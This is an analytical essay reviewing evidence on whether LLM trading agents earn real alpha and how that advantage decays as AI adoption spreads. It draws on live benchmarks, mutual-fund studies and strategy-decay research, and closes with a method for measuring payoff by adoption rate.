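Live arenas avoid data leaks and memorisation altogether, because nobody knows tomorrow's prices. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng et al., 2025) describes one that covers several markets. Others include LiveTradeBench, AI-Trader and Alpha Arena, whose organiser, nof1, gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade.

Live benchmarks produce little data. LiveTradeBench ran for 50 days. If a year of returns leaves a standard error of 7.2 points on annualized alpha, 50 days leave about 16. Comparisons are fairer between models that trade on the same days, but a model released next year can't be added to such a comparison. *FIDES-Live* (2026) suggests giving each agent several independent accounts, so that results depend less on one sequence of trades. Like repeated runs of a backtest, this would reduce the effect of luck in the agent's choices, but not the effect of market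 conditions during the test period.

The largest record of agents trading for real users comes from DX Research Group, a company that runs such agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers two groups of agents over about six months. In the first, users gave 3,505 agents real cryptocurrency to trade in a tournament of 12 memecoins, which are coins based on jokes. After 21 days, 16.2% of the accounts were in profit. But this was a harsh test, because each trade cost 2.3% and the tournament regularly eliminated the weakest coin.

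The second group traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire. Most of these agents used simulated money at live prices, so the researchers could compare them with small private traders on the same exchange:

| August 2026 | Agents | Private traders |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades that made money, over four days | 41% | 50% |
| Accounts in profit, over a week | 15% | 53% |

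Of the trading evidence, this comes closest to a result against a known set of opponents. The agents would probably have done worse with real money, because the simulation left out some trading costs and closed losing positions too late. But four days is a short window, and the private traders came from a leaderboard, which may favour successful ones. Barton and colleagues also looked at 8 trading styles, 6 prompt templates and 9 groups of agents by start date, and found none with a reliable profit. These negative findings are more believable because Barton and colleagues have a commercial interest in good results.

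Trading results are also hard to credit to the model. A user's risk setting largely determined how much an agent borrowed. The agents' software listed only the three assets that had risen most, and agents picked the third 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not listed. Luck also had a large effect. Otherwise identical set-ups whose schedules differed by 15 minutes ended with −$88 and +$21 in one comparison, and with +$9 and −$75 in another. Barton and colleagues advise treating the trading day, not the single trade, as the unit of evidence, because trades on the same day rise and fall together. Counting each trade separately made their confidence intervals about 2.5 times too narrow.

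They also saved 416 situations that their agents had faced and gave them to three frontier models, including Claude Fable 5. On average, the models' choices fell short of the best achievable result by between 263.3 and 264.4 basis points, and the differences between models were far smaller than the uncertainty. A replay like this can compare any number of models, including future ones, on identical decisions, but it can't show how other traders would have reacted.

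*The Alpha Illusion* (2026), by Ye, Han and colleagues, argues that no public evidence yet supports claims that language-model trading agents are ready to manage money. According to harbourfrontquant's *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, the paper attributes this to leaked information, missing costs, short samples and multiple testing. It adds that better testing wouldn't solve everything, since a model's confident wording is not a probability that anyone can trade on. The paper recommends using language models to extract information from news and company filings, and separate programs for forecasting, risk and execution. Because its argument concerns standards of evidence, it can show that a claim of profit lacks support, but not that the agent is unprofitable.

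None of this work tests the systems of specialist trading firms. The agents in rta-bench-1 used public prices and published headlines, and made one decision a week. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* says that an agent with proprietary data or a proven signal is a different system. Firms with such systems have good reason to keep them secret, so public studies probably understate what the best AI trading systems can do.

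### Separating skill from crowding in mutual funds

Human fund managers have left a much longer record, which allows researchers to ask whether managers got better while the competition got tougher. Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2015), in *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, studied 3,126 actively managed US stock funds from 1979 to 2011. They measured each fund's monthly return before fees, minus the return of an index of similar stocks. In simplified form, their model is

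R = a + b × N + e

where R is the fund's return above its index in a given month, a is the fund's skill, and N is the share of the US stock market that active funds owned the month before. The number b shows how much a larger industry reduces each fund's return. It should be negative, because funds that chase the same underpriced stocks push up their prices and leave less profit for one another. The skill a is what the fund would earn with no rivals and only a dollar to invest. The full model also includes the fund's own size and how much it trades.

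Between 1979 and 2011, N rose from 2.4% to 16.8%. Each additional percentage point of N lowered a fund's return by about 20 basis points a year, or almost 40 in the more reliable data from 1993 onwards. Average skill rose from 24 to 42 basis points a month. *Alpha and the Paradox of Skill* quotes an August 2013 draft that estimated a rise from −5 to +13, which is the same 18-point increase from a lower starting level.

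Fund performance showed no upward trend over the same years. Pástor and colleagues conclude that funds became more skilled but that the industry's growth cancelled out the benefit, which is an example of the Red Queen effect.

In the model, each fund's skill is fixed, so average skill can rise only if newer funds are more skilled than older ones. There is evidence that they are, since funds up to three years old beat funds older than ten years by 0.9% a year before fees. A typical fund's return also fell as the fund aged, but this decline disappeared once the researchers accounted for industry growth.

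The conclusion depends heavily on b, because average performance was flat and the estimated rise in skill comes almost entirely from the correction for industry size. At 20 basis points a year for each point of N, the industry's 14.4-point growth had lowered each fund's performance by about 24 basis points a month by 2011, slightly more than the estimated rise in skill.

Part of b could be due to something else that changed over the same decades, such as easy opponents leaving the market. Swedroe (2015), in *Scale Works Against Active Skill*, notes that households owned more than 90% of US company shares at the end of the Second World War and about 20% by 2008. Pástor and colleagues tested whether N was only a stand-in for the passage of time by adding a time trend to the model. The effect of N strengthened from −0.033% to −0.085% a month for each point. This is good evidence that N is more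 than a stand-in for time, but it also shows that the estimated effect, and so the estimated rise in skill, depends on what else is in the model.

The effect of a fund's own size is harder to measure. Good funds attract money, so a plain comparison of large and small funds mixes the effect of size with that of skill. Giving each fund its own skill level solves that problem but makes size look harmful, because a lucky month makes a fund larger just before its returns fall back to normal. After correcting for both problems, Pástor and colleagues estimated that an extra $100 million lowers a fund's return by about 2.5 basis points a year, an effect they couldn't distinguish from zero.

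*Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* measures skill in dollars, by multiplying a fund's return above its benchmark, before fees, by the money it manages. By this measure the average fund generated about $3.2 million a year, and differences between funds lasted as long as ten years. The study finds that skill shows up mainly in a fund's size, and much less in its return above the benchmark, because investors send more money to better managers until those managers have more than they can put into their best ideas.

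Peter Lynch's career at the Magellan fund shows how far alpha and dollar gains can diverge. In Lynch's first five years, the fund beat its benchmark by 2% a month on average assets of about $40 million, a gain of $0.8 million a month. In his last five years, it beat its benchmark by only 0.2% a month, but its assets grew to more than $10 billion, so the monthly gain rose to about $20 million, roughly 25 times as much. Similarly, a strategy that earns an AI agent alpha in a $100,000 simulated account may not work with a thousand times as much money.

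## Estimating how an advantage shrinks as others adopt AI

A strategy can fail in a larger account because bigger trades move prices further, and many small accounts following the same strategy have the same effect. A thousand agents with $100,000 each can use up an opportunity as completely as one agent with $100 million. A strategy's alpha shrinks as others trade on the same information, which is called alpha decay. An evaluator who wants to know what an agent will earn next year has to estimate how fast its alpha will decay.

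### How trading uses up a signal

A signal is any information that predicts a price change. Suppose a share costs $10, and an agent reads a company's report and correctly concludes that the share is worth $11. Suppose also that each purchase of 100 shares raises the price by one cent, and that all buyers pay the final price. An agent trading alone does best by buying 5,000 shares, which raises the price to $10.50 and earns the agent 50 cents a share, or $2,500. If it bought more, the higher price would cost it more than the extra shares would earn.

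If n identical agents read the report, each does best by buying 10,000/(n + 1) shares, and each makes $10,000/(n + 1)²:

| Agents | Final price | Profit per agent | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.50 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| 2 | $10.67 | $1,111 | $2,222 |
| 4 | $10.80 | $400 | $1,600 |
| 10 | $10.91 | $83 | $826 |
| 20 | $10.95 | $23 | $454 |

Every agent is right about the share in every row. Their profits fall because their own buying brings the price closer to $11.

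The agents' profit comes from people who sell for less than $11, so it also shrinks if those people become better informed. *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) includes this effect in a theoretical model of a market with quick traders, who understand news at once, and slow ones, who catch up later. When the slow traders start using a good language model, the price jumps closer to the right value as soon as the news appears, and everyone has less to gain from trading on it.

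### Why some profit has to remain

The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that profits can't fall to zero if information costs money. If prices already reflected all information, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so nobody would do any, and prices would stop reflecting it. Prices therefore have to stay wrong by enough to pay for the research.

Suppose analysing the report in the example costs $300. Four agents will do it, since each makes $400 before paying for the analysis. A fifth would bring that down to $278 each, so it stays out, and the price stops 20 cents short of $11. If AI cuts the cost to $80, ten agents take part, each makes $83 before paying for the analysis, and the price stops 9 cents short. Cheaper analysis makes the price more accurate, but some error remains as long as the analysis costs anything.

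Profit before costs is therefore a misleading measure of an agent's advantage. Each of the ten agents makes money before costs but keeps only $3 after them. An agent that could do the same analysis for $20 would keep $63. An advantage lasts longest for traders whose information is cheaper or better than that of the last trader to join. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar summary of the 1980 argument, in which sophisticated investors earn alpha by paying to search for new information and by processing it accurately and quickly.

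### What happens after researchers publish a strategy

Academic papers provide the longest record of strategies becoming public. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 characteristics of companies, such as size or recent price rises, that published studies had found to predict stock returns. For each one, they simulated buying the fifth of stocks with the best predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the worst. They then compared three periods:

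| Period | Average length | Average return per month |
|---|---|---|
| The original study's data | 323 months | 0.582% |
| After the data ended, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% |

In a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier results, the return is 26% lower in the middle period and 58% lower after publication.

The middle period, between the end of a study's data and its publication, helps separate competition from data mining, which means testing many ideas and publishing the ones that happened to work. A predictor that worked by luck should stop working as soon as the data end, while competition should increase once the paper is out. Some traders may have seen early drafts, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% decline in this period as the most that data mining could explain. They attribute at least the further 32 percentage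 points after publication to people trading on the research.

They also checked whether returns had fallen for all predictors over time, for example because trading became cheaper. When they compared predictors within the same month, returns after publication were still 53% lower. There were other signs of competition. After publication, trading volume rose in the stocks concerned, and investors bet more heavily against the stocks with poor predicted returns. Returns after publication were also lower for predictors that involved large, easily traded stocks, where competitors' costs are lowest.

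### Disagreement about the cause

Later studies mostly confirm that returns in the United States fell by about half, but they disagree about why.

In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) deliberately mined data for predictors. They built 29,000 ratios from company accounts, with no theory behind them, and kept those that significantly predicted returns over the periods originally studied for about 200 published predictors. After those periods ended, the published predictors kept 53% of their return and the mined ratios kept 51%, and the two groups declined along nearly the same path. If traders mainly learned from papers, the mined ratios should have held up better than the published predictors.

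This result weakens the claim that publication causes the fall, though it doesn't rule out competition as a cause. The best mined ratios cover the same themes as published research, such as how much a company invests or how many shares it issues, so traders who used the published versions would also have reduced the advantage of the mined ones. Traders could also have found the ratios by mining the data themselves.

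Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, rebuilt 72 published strategies and found that their Sharpe ratios fell by 43% on average after publication. Publication year alone explained 30% of the differences in how much strategies faded, with later ones fading more. Signs of data mining, such as a complicated formula or a result that depends on a few stocks, explained another 15%. Measures of how easily competitors could trade the strategy explained almost none of the remaining differences. The effect of publication year could reflect data mining or competition, since both may have increased over time.

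Evidence from other countries favours competition over luck as the reason predictors of stock returns weaken after publication. *Anomalies Across the Globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2020) tested 241 predictors in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. It suggests that barriers to trading protect profits in the other markets. Predictors that had worked only by luck in American data shouldn't work elsewhere, but *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023) found that most of the predictors it studied also work in a new data set covering 93 countries. Luck could also produce a US-only decline, however, because researchers mostly chose the predictors for their results on US data, which would inflate the early American returns more than the foreign ones.

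*Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) reports that returns were about 25% lower three years after the original data ended, 40% lower after five years and 50% lower after ten. Any part of the returns that was due to luck should disappear within months, so the paper treats the 25% lost by the third year as the most that biased selection could explain, and estimates the true effect at about half of that. On this estimate, roughly three-quarters of the 50% decline is a real loss of profit. I find this gradual decline the most convincing evidence against data mining as the main cause, but it doesn't show whether traders learned of the patterns from the papers or found them independently.

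### A news strategy that faded while its model stayed the same

Lopez-Lira and Tang provide the most direct evidence about language models, in an October 2025 version of their study. They gave GPT-4 news headlines about 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024, all published after the model's training data ended, and asked whether each was good or bad for the company's share price. For overnight news, the simulated strategy bought the stocks with good news at the next opening price, bet against those with bad news, and closed every position at the end of that day. It earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs, mostly from the bets against stocks with bad news.

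They used the same saved copy of GPT-4 throughout. The strategy is therefore a frozen agent playing against a live pool, and any lasting change in its results comes from the market. Its annualized Sharpe ratio fell in every period:

| Period | Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.1 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.6 |

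The standard errors, calculated with a textbook formula, are large because the periods are short. Any single drop could be due to chance. The first and last figures differ by about two standard errors, so a real decline is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

Lopez-Lira and Tang call the link to adoption suggestive. Monthly visits to ChatGPT's website rose from about 152 million in November 2022 to more than 1.5 billion by the end of 2023, while the strategy's advantage was shrinking. But the largest drop, from 6.54 to 3.68, came mostly before ChatGPT was released, and the study used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. Traders may have used earlier language models in 2022, and Lopez-Lira and Tang cite evidence that hedge funds' use of generative AI rose sharply that year. They acknowledge that the market may also have changed in other ways. Traders may also have become faster at reading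 news without language models.

To help separate these explanations, an evaluator could run an older method, such as counting positive and negative words, on the same headlines as a control. If both strategies weakened equally, the cause would probably be something other than language models. The test is imperfect because traders with language models would also use up the simpler signal, but a much larger drop for GPT-4 would point to adoption.

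### A formula for the half-life of alpha

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, propose a formula for how long an advantage lasts:

h = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

Here h is the half-life, the time the advantage takes to halve. The rate θ is how fast the advantage would fade without AI, and δ is the extra rate due to AI. The natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, appears because a quantity that shrinks at a steady rate r per month halves every 0.693/r months.

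Meng and Chen set θ at 0.012 a month, based on McLean and Pontiff's results, which gives a half-life of 0.693/0.012, or 58 months. They put the current half-life at 18 months. That requires a total rate of 0.0385, so δ has to be about 0.027. In their model, δ is

δ = N × φ × ρ × a / λ

where N is the number of institutions, φ is the adoption rate, ρ is how alike the adopters' signals are, a is how aggressively they trade, and λ is how far each trade moves the price. They estimate φ at 0.7 and ρ at 0.6.

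In their list of settings, Meng and Chen take the 18 months from the recent decay of strategies and work backwards to δ. The figure is therefore an input to the formula, although the paper's summary presents it as a prediction. The evidence for the rest of the model is also calibrated simulation. They generated artificial investment portfolios that matched the statistics of real US filings, and these portfolios became 42% more alike between 2013 and 2024. The decline in hedge-fund alpha that they report, from 3.6% to 1.0% a year, also comes from simulated funds. These results show that the model can reproduce a pattern when its settings are chosen to fit, but not that AI caused the pattern. Meng and Chen acknowledge that establishing a causal link remains a challenge.

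The formula can be checked against the record of published predictors without any simulation. The observed figures here are averages over the preceding three years, so the formula's figures are too:

| Time since the original data ended | Observed loss of return | Loss with a 58-month half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 19% |
| 5 years | 40% | 39% |
| 10 years | 50% | 70% |

The formula fits well for five years and then fails, because the observed returns level off at about half. Chen and colleagues found the same flattening between the fifth and tenth years.

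The model's own equations suggest why. In them, θ + δ is the speed at which a single mispricing closes, and new mispricings keep arriving. At a fixed adoption rate, a strategy's average profit therefore doesn't fade towards zero. It settles at a lower level, equal to θ/(θ + δ) of what it would be without AI. If λ stays constant, which is one of the versions Meng and Chen consider, the settings above give:

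| Adoption rate φ | Half-life | Profit compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 months | 100% |
| 35% | 27 months | 47% |
| 70% | 18 months | 31% |
| 100% | 14 months | 24% |

The last column is more useful to someone deciding whether to adopt AI, because it gives a payoff for each adoption rate. Its values are only illustrative, since δ depends on the assumed 18 months.

### Whether AI funds crowd into the same trades

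The model's explanation depends on adopters being alike, and data on real funds cast doubt on that. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, identified hedge funds whose strategy descriptions mention using AI to make predictions and trading signals. *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the average correlation between the returns of two AI-driven funds was 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other funds. A correlation of 1 means that two funds always move together, and 0 means that their returns are unrelated. Ten funds with an average correlation r spread risk as well as 10/(1 + 9r) unrelated funds, so ten AI-driven funds are equivalent to about 8.4 unrelated funds, and ten other funds to about 4.7.

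But the AI-driven funds' lead over other funds still fell, from about 0.5% a month before 2017 to an amount indistinguishable from zero afterwards. Early adopters lost their lead too, so the decline doesn't come only from weaker funds joining later. The monthly lead shrank by an estimated average of about 0.06 percentage points a year, so a lead of 0.5 points would take about four years to halve. That is much longer than 18 months, although a lead over other funds is not the same as the profit from one signal.

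AI funds can lose their lead even if their returns are only weakly correlated with each other. Other funds may have improved, with or without AI, which would shrink the lead without making AI funds alike. Competition may also have eliminated the profits from signals the AI funds shared, leaving mostly returns they earned in different ways. Because the correlation covers each fund's whole portfolio, it could miss crowding in a few trades. The figures are evidence against the model's prediction that the returns of AI funds become harder to tell apart as adoption rises. However, AI-driven funds held only about $12 billion in 2024, so adoption by this definition was still low.

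The correlation result also needs some caution because it has reversed. The 2025 version of *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* reported that AI funds moved together more than other funds. The finding probably depends on how researchers classify the funds and which ones they compare.

Agents built on language models may be much more alike than these funds. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, cite a study in which ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. They also gave three current models a fake headline about a company, and all three sold all their shares in it.

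### Measuring a payoff-by-adoption curve

A payoff-by-adoption curve shows what an agent earns at each adoption rate. Similarity matters as much as the rate itself. Suppose that, in the example of the $11 share, there are several such opportunities in different companies and each agent finds one of them. The adopters' profit then depends on how many of them find the same one:

| Adopters | All find the same signal | Split evenly over two signals | Split evenly over four signals |
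|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $400 | $1,111 | $2,500 |
| 8 | $123 | $400 | $1,111 |
| 16 | $35 | $123 | $400 |

Doubling the number of signals has the same effect as halving the number of adopters. Testing an agent only against exact copies of itself will therefore make its advantage seem to shrink too fast, and assuming that all adopters differ will make it seem to last too long.

An evaluator can estimate the curve in six steps:

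1. Define what counts as adoption. Meng and Chen quote a survey in which 91% of asset managers used or planned to use AI, while by Chen, Sialm and Xu's definition, only about 2.7% of hedge funds were AI-driven in 2023. A curve is useless if its readers can't tell which of these it refers to.
2. Choose several adoption rates, such as 5%, 25%, 50% and 75%. Keep the number of players constant and replace non-adopters with adopters. Record the payoffs of both groups after costs, since the gain from adopting is the difference between them, as with G in the four-strategy example.
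3. Vary how alike the adopters are. Run exact copies, then the same model with different instructions and data, then different models. Measure the similarity, for example by how often two agents make the same choice beyond what chance would produce.
4. State how the other players react. From an even mix of R, P and S, R scores 50% at any adoption rate as long as P and S stay equally common. If 40% of players use R and all the others switch to P, R scores 26%. It is worth running both cases, with rivals who never change and rivals who respond.
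5. Include bad days. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a crash of 9.2% became one of 17.3% when 400 agents sold as prices fell. An average over calm days would miss that loss.
6. Report the whole curve with its date, the margin of error at each point and an estimate of current adoption. The models, their costs and the rivals all change, so a curve from early 2025 is a poor guide to late 2026.

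Evaluators can't set the adoption rate in a real market, so they need a simulator or natural differences in adoption. They can compare countries, as Jacobs and Müller did, or study sudden changes in access. Meng and Chen cite a study that used Italy's ban on ChatGPT, and propose comparing funds that rely heavily on text with other funds before and after each major model release. Tracking one frozen agent over several years, as Lopez-Lira and Tang did, gives results at different adoption rates, but other market conditions change too.

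### Which domains have the data

Games are the easiest case, because an evaluator who has the payoff matrix can calculate how an agent's advantage shrinks without playing more games. If a fraction p of an agent's games are against copies of itself, its expected score is p × 50% plus (1 − p) times its score against everyone else. GPT-5.2, which won 57% to 76% of its poker matches against each rival on Game Arena, would win between 53.5% and 63% if half its opponents were copies of itself. The calculation assumes that the other players don't adapt.

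Results by adoption rate are scarce outside games and finance, though security contests come closest to providing them. Hack The Box's count of AI agents gives one adoption rate for one event, while the picoCTF and Codeforces records don't show who used AI. None of these sources shows how much an entrant gained from using AI at a given adoption rate. Organisers could collect that data by asking entrants to declare their tools and publishing separate scores each year for those who used AI and those who didn't, though some entrants would have a reason to lie.
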